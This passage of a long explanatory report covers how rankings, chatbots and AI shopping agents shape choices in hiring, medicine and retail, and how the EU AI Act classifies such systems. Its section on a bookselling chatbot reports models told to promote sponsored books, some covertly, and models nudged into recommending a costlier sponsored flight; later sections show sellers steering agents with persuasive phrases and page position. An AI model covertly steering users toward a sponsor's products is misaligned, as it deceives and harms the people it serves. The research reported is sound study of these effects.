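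The exposure figures are estimates. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that unusual-looking items draw more attention than their position predicts, so an applicant with a striking profile may get more exposure than the formula estimates.

### Does fairer exposure lead to fairer hiring?

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how ranking affects hiring choices, using three lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women. The researchers asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers and pick four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, which put the women mostly in the bottom half, some saw a random order, and others saw a "fair" order that moved the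 women up to second, fourth and sixth place.

The table shows the percentage of picks that went to women, who made up 30% of each list.

| Job | Picks counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First pick | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First pick | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
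| Shopping | First pick | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order made women much more likely to be the first pick, which matters most to a customer who needs only one mover, but it had a smaller effect on who made it into the four. Shuffling the list produced at least half of the gain in first picks. Much of the women's disadvantage therefore came from TaskRabbit's order and disappeared without any special correction.

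Participants could see all ten workers on one screen, so the effort of scrolling doesn't explain these effects. The researchers also told them that an algorithm had ranked the workers using full résumés they couldn't see, so participants had a good reason to trust the order.

Fair exposure may not produce fair selection because reordering a list mainly changes how much attention each worker gets, while selection also depends on the worker's appeal, as in the examination model. On one list, several men had completed hundreds of jobs, while no woman had completed more than 141. Moving the women up that list raised their share of the four workers picked for a moving job only from 16.5% to 18.4%. On another list, where nobody had completed more than two jobs, the fair order raised the women's share from 11.9% to 21.6%.

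Employers' preferences about gender also affected the results. In a second version of the experiment, Sühr and his co-authors swapped the workers' genders but kept their records and positions the same. In the fair order, the three men now in the minority got 30.9% of the picks for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the women with the same records and positions in the first version. For event staffing, the men got 27.6% and the women 32.4%.

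Designers could try to make a ranker offset such preferences. If employers choose 20% of the men they look at but only 15% of equally good women, women would need a third more exposure to be chosen as often. But the designers would have to estimate how prejudiced employers are in each line of work, and a correction that suited movers would be wrong for event staff.

These employers were paid less than a dollar to play a role, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real hiring. Swapping the workers' genders still provides good evidence that equal exposure can lead to unequal selection, because nothing else about the workers changed.

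### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Besides ranking candidates, hiring software often marks the ones it recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct recommendations that favoured one race. The 528 participants, recruited online, completed 1,526 usable rounds of CV screening for 16 occupations.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four of the candidates, two white and two non-white, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. They based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs, and added an extreme level at which the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates.

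The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager. Participants had to choose three people, so they could not choose equal numbers from both groups.

| AI's recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Extremely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
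| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely pro-non-white | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference in these jobs until the AI's recommendations favored one race. Their choices then matched moderate bias almost exactly and followed extreme bias about 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for low-paid jobs.

Thinking poorly of the AI's recommendations did not reliably stop people from being influenced by them. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, extreme bias in favour of non-white candidates still made them about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted extreme bias when it matched familiar stereotypes, but not when it went against them. They may not have recognised the bias that went against stereotypes.

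The figures may overstate how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so a participant gave up nothing by letting the AI break the tie. Wilson and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15% of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so this may have removed some rounds in which people were ignoring the AI, along with those in which they weren't paying attention. But ties are common near the cut-off of a real shortlist, and a biased recommendation can do a lot of damage there.

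### Automation bias in medicine

Medical experiments are a harder test because the reviewer is an expert and the case has a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

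Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

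The 73.3% figure averages cases with good and bad advice, so the damage in the three altered cases was probably about twice what the overall gap suggests. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without help.

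Deferring to a machine can be sensible if it is usually right. If a hospital's software is wrong in one case in a hundred, its doctors' trust in it may do more good than harm. But even when the average error rate is low, the errors can fall mostly on the same people. If many employers use a hiring tool that underrates people with a gap in their employment, those people can lose out every time they apply.

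### A case where review helped

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, improved on a biased list. For each job, they search more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, software has recommended 100 candidates before they start searching, though they can skip this list. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They calculated the ratio of women's to men's chances of being selected from the database by recruiters or by the software. A ratio of 1 means equal chances.

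| Candidates selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices when they skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' choices when they used the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found through their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced fairer results than either alone. The advantage over recruiters alone is uncertain because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore reflect differences between the jobs rather than the effect of the list.

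The evidence that recruiters improved on the software is stronger, because it compares the two on the same jobs. Where recruiters used the list, automatically contacting the software's top recommendations would have produced a ratio of 0.71, while the recruiters' own choices produced 0.85. Their choices don't seem to have led to worse matches, since candidates responded positively, if anything, very slightly more often when the ratio was higher.

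The ratio does not adjust for qualifications or for the kinds of jobs on offer. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were fair, so the remaining gap between 0.85 and 1 is not proof of discrimination.

Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, Jobindex's recruiters could search for people the software had not recommended. Those searches produced the most balanced results. Jobindex now hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, but the software may have learned its bias from records made when recruiters could still see these details.

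### What a reviewer needs to overrule a list

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the software shortlists 25. At a minute per CV, about the pace in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, a recruiter can review the shortlist in under half an hour. Reviewing all 500 would take more than eight hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. Even at Jobindex, recruiters saw search entries for an average of 106 people per job and opened about 24 CVs. The company tells them to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that this partly explains why the balance between men and women varied from month to month.

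More time won't help much if the reviewer can't tell that something is wrong. If the order of three men and three women were random, the men would fill the top three places one time in 20, so a recruiter who sees such a list can't conclude that the software is biased. Such bias shows up only across many lists, and a recruiter usually sees just a few. An explanation next to each score may not help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

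Reviewers also need an incentive to disagree with the ranking. A recruiter who rejects the top-ranked applicant and hires someone who fails may have to explain that decision, while one who follows the list can blame the software. If the software has ranked an excellent applicant too low, the recruiter will probably never find out. MedPath's record of the ChatGPT trial lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives that reward speed among the factors that can worsen automation bias.

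Better software can also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel." If an employer improves its ranker, the software may therefore make fewer errors, but recruiters may catch a smaller share of them.

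### The people nobody reviews

None of this helps applicants the reviewer never sees. Under the formula 1/log₂(1 + position), the 26th applicant gets about a fifth of the first one's exposure, but if the recruiter stops after 25, that applicant gets none. The European Commission describes background-check software whose "high risk" label can lead an employer to exclude applicants before anyone opens their file, even though the process formally includes human review. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

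Triage nurses are better placed to catch mistakes because they see each patient themselves. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes software for American emergency departments that recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5 for each arriving patient. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and can assign a different level. A patient the software wrongly rates as low priority may still face a dangerous wait.

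The evidence on triage tools in primary care is fairly reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools rated 2% to 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, depending on the study and how it defined this error. No study reported serious harm attributable to the AI, though studies of a few hundred cases could easily miss a rare death.

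An employer could copy part of this arrangement by having recruiters read some rejected CVs at random. Suppose ten of the 475 people left off the shortlist are as good as those on it. Reading 25 of the rejected CVs would double the recruiter's work and give about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Most of the ten would still miss out on that job, but after a few vacancies the employer would have evidence about whom its software overlooks.

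## When a chatbot presents the options or an AI agent chooses

A traveller who asks a chatbot for a hotel in Lisbon may get three names with a few sentences about each, instead of a list of several hundred. The chatbot still leaves the choice to the traveller, but it also writes the reasons for choosing. A traveller can also hand the choice to an AI agent, software that operates websites and apps on a person's behalf. The agent reads a ranked list and acts on it, so the traveller may never see the list.

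### What a short answer leaves out

A hotel in 20th place on a booking site still gets a few visitors, but one that a chatbot doesn't mention gets none from that answer unless the user asks for more. In the examination model, the chatbot sets the chance that people look at each hotel, and the way it describes a hotel can also change that hotel's appeal.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, followed people from their chatbot conversations to twenty large online shops, using a panel that had agreed to share its browsing. When an answer named a specific product at a shop the person hadn't visited in the past week, 2.07% led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. Visits to the shop's other products also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5, so the answer didn't stop people from looking at other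 products.

The study is observational, and someone who asks about running watches may already be about to shop for one. But on days when these shoppers opened a product page at the shop, 44% saw a product from their own answer, while 1.5% saw one from a similar answer given to someone else. General interest in running watches can't explain that gap. Iannelli and Ai work for a company called Scrunch AI, which doesn't disclose the panel's size. Their data cover visits, not purchases.

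### A chatbot that sells books

The best evidence on how wording affects choices comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

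After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The right-hand column shows the average share of those guesses that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
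| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order alone had very little effect, and the result for the search page wasn't significantly different from chance. This gives some support to the view that ranking is low-risk, at least when keen readers choose among books they can easily compare. Changing the chatbot's wording raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, or about one participant in three. The five models had similar effects.

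Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias, though most of those who did could say which books it had favoured. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it often attached caveats to the others. Caveats and flat descriptions of the unsponsored books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored ones did, but this is only a correlation because the models picked their own tactics. If it reflects cause and effect, it helps explain why labels did so little, since a label on a sponsored book doesn't warn people about a lukewarm description of a different book.

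The experiment is weaker evidence that participants ended up with worse books. They could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups with a promotional chatbot, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it.

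However, the sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of readers' favourites, and nobody had to pay for them. A real sponsor might be selling something worse or more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged by the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The test did not measure whether travellers would have followed these recommendations.

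### Can users protect themselves?

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the "Sponsored" labels and warning, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the groups with and without labels took part a few weeks apart.

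A disclosure about the chatbot's aims may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion. About 79% of the people who saw this disclosure remembered it afterwards. Another group saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, but they can't have learned much from it, since 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they were talking to AI. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of the experiment with books, which was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

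Users can also ask for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes it harder to describe one option warmly and leave out another's lower price. But users have to think of asking, and most people in the book experiment suspected nothing.

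### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 businesses had advertised and that advertisements were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries and reports only 20,000 advertisers in late August. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, though not all of them see advertisements.

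OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company promises to label ads and keep them visually separate from the answer. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats.

If OpenAI keeps to this rule, the 61% figure from the book experiment doesn't describe ChatGPT. A labelled box beside an independent answer is closer to the neutral chatbot, which barely changed what people chose. The experiment shows what a company could achieve by telling its model to sell, but it contains no evidence that OpenAI or any other company has done so. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because they can't see the instructions a company gives its model.

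Google sells advertisements in AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of its search engine. In late October it announced an expansion to 10 more countries, and in the United States it began showing sponsored results when users ask follow-up questions, according to Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. Google promises clear labels, but it seems to be testing a layout that mixes sponsored products with ordinary ones. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, couldn't tell from screenshots of the test whether the items under "All products" were advertisements. Schwartz writes about search engines for a living, so ordinary shoppers are unlikely to do better.

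In November, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reported four sponsored placements in a single answer. Google may also add advertisements to its separate Gemini app. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind job listing describes plans for ads in the app based on users' conversations.

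### Agents in a mock shop

An AI agent can read a whole page at once and doesn't get tired of scrolling. If position effects came only from the effort of looking further down the page, agents shouldn't show any.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this in a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. They told each agent to choose something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page with the products in random positions. They also randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to estimate each factor's effect separately.

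All three models tested preferred the top row. The table shows how often each agent would choose a product in each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the paper's estimates. Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Agent | Top row, left to right | Bottom row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
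| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had roughly the same effect as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of only about 17%. The best column also differed between models, so a shop can't assume the top left corner is best for every agent.

Telling the agents to ignore position didn't substantially reduce its effect. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price, but options at the top of the page still had an advantage. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so it doesn't come from how the models process images.

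Agents were somewhat less likely to choose products labelled as advertising. If a product had a 10% chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label raised it to between 20% and 43%, so a shop could use that label to steer agents towards products it wants to sell. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that the "Sponsored" label had a larger effect when agents chose between software tools. In four of five models, it reduced how often agents chose a tool with a sales-heavy description by 26 to 34 percentage points. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model.

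In the mock shop, the newest models almost never broke an explicit instruction, such as a budget or a required brand, but they did worse when they had to spot a small advantage themselves. When one product had a slightly higher rating than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it about 29% of the time. Stating exact requirements therefore leaves less room for a product's position to affect the choice, but vague requests such as "find me a good stapler" are also normal.

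The mock shop was a single page with no detailed product pages, so the agents couldn't investigate further. Allouah and colleagues also didn't run the same test on people, so the results don't show whether position influences agents more or less than it influences human shoppers.

### Pricing a seller's influence

Sellers can also influence agents through what they write. Counting how often a phrase wins a sale is a poor measure of this influence, because two phrases can both win nearly every time when prices are equal. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, instead measure how large a price rise each phrase can offset:

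1. They show an agent two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and add a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them.
2. They raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's.
3. At each price they repeat the choice many times, with the product appearing first in half of the trials.
4. They find the price rise at which the agent chooses the product exactly half the time. This is the sentence's price-equivalent.

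For example, if an agent chose the product in 60% of trials at a 12% price rise and in 40% at an 18% rise, the price-equivalent would be 15%. The table shows three results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| What the seller wrote | Chosen at equal price | Price rise it offset |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the other product's text said that one in ten return it) | 72% | 22.3% |

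The scarcity claim won more often than the claim about buyers keeping the product, but it was worth far less money. The last row is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent shops carefully, because both products' texts gave the same information.

The main results cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, Amazon's Nova Micro and two Llama models. The researchers also tested Jev, a newer model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The same sentence could affect models very differently. The experts' recommendation offset a price rise of 19.8% with GPT-4o, but one of only 1.6% with Claude Sonnet. A high price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices, as with Nova Micro.

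### How much is first place worth to an agent?

GPT-4o chose the first of two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference looks small partly because in many trials one product was clearly cheaper or had a persuasive sentence, which left less room for position to affect the choice. When the added sentence had little effect, GPT-4o chose the first option about 65% of the time. Jev chose the first option in 60.1% of its trials, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%.

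When neither product had an added sentence and the prices were equal, every model almost always chose the product listed first. Most switched to the other product for a small saving. Being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2% for the models that were highly sensitive to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

A value of 3.2% is far below the near-doubling of price that Allouah and colleagues estimated for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The two studies used different models, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Buecheler and colleagues' agents compared two nearly identical products, so they could choose on price alone. In the mock shop, agents compared eight products that differed in price, brand, rating and number of reviews, so no single number was enough to identify the best choice. Voters likewise rely more on ballot order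 when they have little other information. Most shopping is more like the mock shop, so the lower figure offers little reassurance.

Far stronger models have replaced most of those in both studies, and neither study included the leading models of late 2026. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, newer models made fewer mistakes about price. Position effects may have shrunk too, but this needs testing.

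*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated shopping platforms and sellers that each learned to exploit such biases. Consumers did 37% worse when both learned, even though the platform and sellers never communicated. The simulation contained no real shops or AI models, and Affonso set the strength of the agent's biases in advance, so it illustrates how the harm could arise but doesn't measure how large it would be.

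### One ranker, different readers

Suppose a booking site sends the same eight hotels, in the same order, to a traveller's screen, to a chatbot and to an agent. The traveller can re-sort the list and may think of somewhere to stay that isn't on it. The chatbot may mention three of the hotels and advise the traveller against two of them. The agent may book one. The ranker does the same job in all three cases, so knowing what it does isn't enough to predict which of these will happen.

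An agent can also repeat the same mistake for a very large number of people. If GPT-4.1 booked for 1,000 travellers and chose among eight equally good hotels the way it chose among identical products in the mock shop, the top-left hotel would get about 374 bookings and the bottom-right one about 43. Human travellers vary more, so some would start looking elsewhere on the page.

Many agents still ask before they buy. According to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini can operate food-delivery and taxi apps for some phone owners in Britain, India and Japan, but the user confirms the order. Confirmation protects people from an order that is plainly wrong. It protects them much less from position effects, because someone who approves a £14 curry on the final screen may never learn that the agent passed over a better one for £11.

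The firm that runs the ranker may not know who or what is reading its lists. In Iannelli and Ai's data, 89% of shop visits that followed a chatbot's recommendation carried no sign of the chatbot, and more than half followed an ordinary web search. A shop would conclude from its own records that those customers had found the product themselves.

The AI agent reading the list can also change while the ranker stays the same. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference in the mock shop switched from the bottom row to the top, and it bought a substantially different mix of products.

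## How laws sort AI systems by function

The EU's AI Act mainly uses function-based tiering, assigning a system to a risk class by the task it is meant to perform. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is therefore high-risk, while software that ranks hotels for a traveller is not, even though the two can be nearly identical. A firm can usually work out its system's class without measuring the system's effects on people.

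High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must make sure they perform accurately, and must assess and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A person must be able to oversee each system. Some organisations will also have to assess how a system would affect people's rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission is seeking comments on a template for that assessment.

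### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The Act has two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The second, which matters more for rankers, covers uses listed in Annex III. These fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under this route only if its purpose matches one of the specific uses listed.

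The provider's description of a system largely determines its purpose, but a provider can't exclude a use with a disclaimer alone. If a company's terms of service forbid using its software for hiring while its sales material shows recruiters using it, hiring still counts as one of its purposes.

These details come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December, so some of the reasoning could still change.

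The duties don't apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list, partly because the technical standards that firms need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

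### Four kinds of exempt task

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system whose purpose is on the list if the system performs one of four kinds of minor task. The examples below are based on the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
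| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

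No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their work performance, preferences or reliability. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who would do a job well is. Most software that ranks job applicants therefore can't be exempt. The profiling rule doesn't affect a hotel site that studies its visitors' habits, because a system needs an exemption only if its purpose is on the list.

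Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must record their reasons and register the system in an EU database before launch. The 2026 amendments simplified registration but still require it. National authorities can ask for the provider's reasons, overrule its decision, and fine it if it misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Why human review doesn't lower the class

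The European Commission gives almost no weight to the person who makes the final choice when it classifies an AI system, although the argument for treating presentation-only systems as low-risk depends on that person. It reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems need human oversight anyway. A provider therefore can't make a hiring tool low-risk by requiring a recruiter to approve each result. The recruiter's role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

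This fits much of the evidence on reviewers. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study mostly followed even extremely biased recommendations, so a recruiter's approval may add little protection. But recruiters at Jobindex did improve on a biased list. Under the draft, such careful review by customers would not count in the provider's favor when the system is classified, although it would help with the duties that follow.

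Ranking usually counts against an exemption. The Commission regards a score, a rank or a label such as "less useful" as a value judgement, which goes beyond a narrow procedural task. In one of its examples, software for visa applications can scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and stay exempt, but it could lose the exemption if it ranked the documents by merit or hid some of them. Describing the ranking as preparatory doesn't help if the output is a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case.

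Search software is harder to classify. The Commission would exempt software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. But if a search for "welder" finds 400 CVs, the database has to show them in some order. Sorting them by date seems to fit the exemption, while sorting them by predicted suitability is clearly ranking. Sorting by how closely the words match falls somewhere in between, but if a recruiter reads only the first 25 CVs, that order determines which 375 go unread.

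A company can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranker into parts. A hiring platform might use several models in sequence, as Airbnb does for homes, and argue that the first only does preparatory work because it just retrieves CVs. The Commission would treat the linked models as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A tool that is genuinely separate, such as a file converter, can remain exempt.

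A provider also can't avoid the high-risk class by proving that its system is harmless, because the draft allows no separate assessment of harm beyond the four exemptions. A supplier of hiring software could run a trial with thousands of applicants, find that the software treats men and women equally well, and still have a high-risk system. Conversely, a system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even though the draft states that "certain risks might remain".

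These laws still take a system's effects into account. They exempt systems that don't "materially influence" a decision, and the Commission tells providers of hiring tools to consider applicants' career prospects and the risk of discrimination. Providers therefore have to judge how much their software is likely to influence decisions, but they don't have to measure that influence.

### Who is ranked, and who controls the ranking

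The European Commission gives many examples from employment, and some of them concern very similar software.

| What the system does | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks self-employed workers for customers | High-risk | It shapes their access to future work |
| Targets job ads at particular social media users | High-risk | It affects who learns about a vacancy |
| Matches jobseekers and vacancies for an employment agency | High-risk | It affects which vacancies people see and whom the agency refers |
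| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker | Not high-risk | The jobseeker controls it and the employer doesn't |
| Suggests busy areas to couriers | Not high-risk | Couriers can ignore it without penalty |
| Suggests flights and hotels for business trips | Not high-risk | It doesn't determine anyone's work or career |

The first example describes a site much like TaskRabbit. Customers can pick anyone on the list, but that doesn't protect a mover ranked ninth. The Commission classifies the system by how it can affect the people on the list, which addresses one of the main objections to the low-risk view.

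Similarly, a system that uses profiling to place job ads is always high-risk. This seems to cover the software that delivers job ads on a platform like Facebook, even if the employer targets every adult in a city, because the software still picks which of them see the ad. The rule doesn't cover an ad placed according to the content of a web page, since anyone who visits the page can see it.

The third and fourth examples are the hardest to reconcile. A system that lists the same vacancies in the same order can be high-risk when an employment agency uses it and ordinary when a jobseeker does. It is sensible to treat the two differently because a jobseeker who dislikes a tool can try another, but usually can't choose which software the agency's caseworkers use. Still, people miss a vacancy whether they never scroll down to it or never see the ad.

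On a commercial job site, the jobseeker starts the search, but employers may be paying for a better position in the results. The Commission's example assumes that the employer has no control over the ranking, so it doesn't settle cases where employers can pay to influence it.

### Hotels, shops and feeds

Nothing on the list covers ranking hotels or products for consumers. The closest example is the business travel tool, which appears among the employment examples only because the employer provides it. The Commission mentions that employees can still book something else within company policy, but it also relies on the fact that the tool doesn't determine work assignments, appraisals, promotions or dismissals.

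The employment entry could cover more systems than it first seems to, because it includes "access to self-employment". The European Commission treats the freelancer site as high-risk because it determines which self-employed people customers see. A video feed similarly affects which creators find the audience they live off, and a booking site affects whether guests see someone's spare room. In a footnote, the Commission says that software for evaluating tenders or proposals isn't high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one, unless in practice the software selects or excludes the person. That distinction between a person and what they offer is fairly easy to apply to a room and its owner, but harder to apply to a video and its creator. The Commission probably doesn't mean to cover every video feed, but its reasoning about freelancers doesn't clearly exclude them.

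The high-risk list also includes systems intended to influence elections or referendums. The conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X wouldn't by itself make the feed high-risk, because a platform can design a feed to hold people's attention without intending to influence how they vote. A feed designed to favour a candidate would be on the list even if it didn't change how anyone voted.

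Ranking systems outside the high-risk class still face other rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists harmful manipulation among the practices that the Act bans, whatever the system's task. The 2026 amendments make the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into very large platforms and search engines. That Act is a separate EU law with its own risk assessments and audits. The biggest feeds therefore face scrutiny because they are part of very large platforms, not because of where they fall in the AI Act's list.

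### A list or a single answer: the American rule for doctors' software

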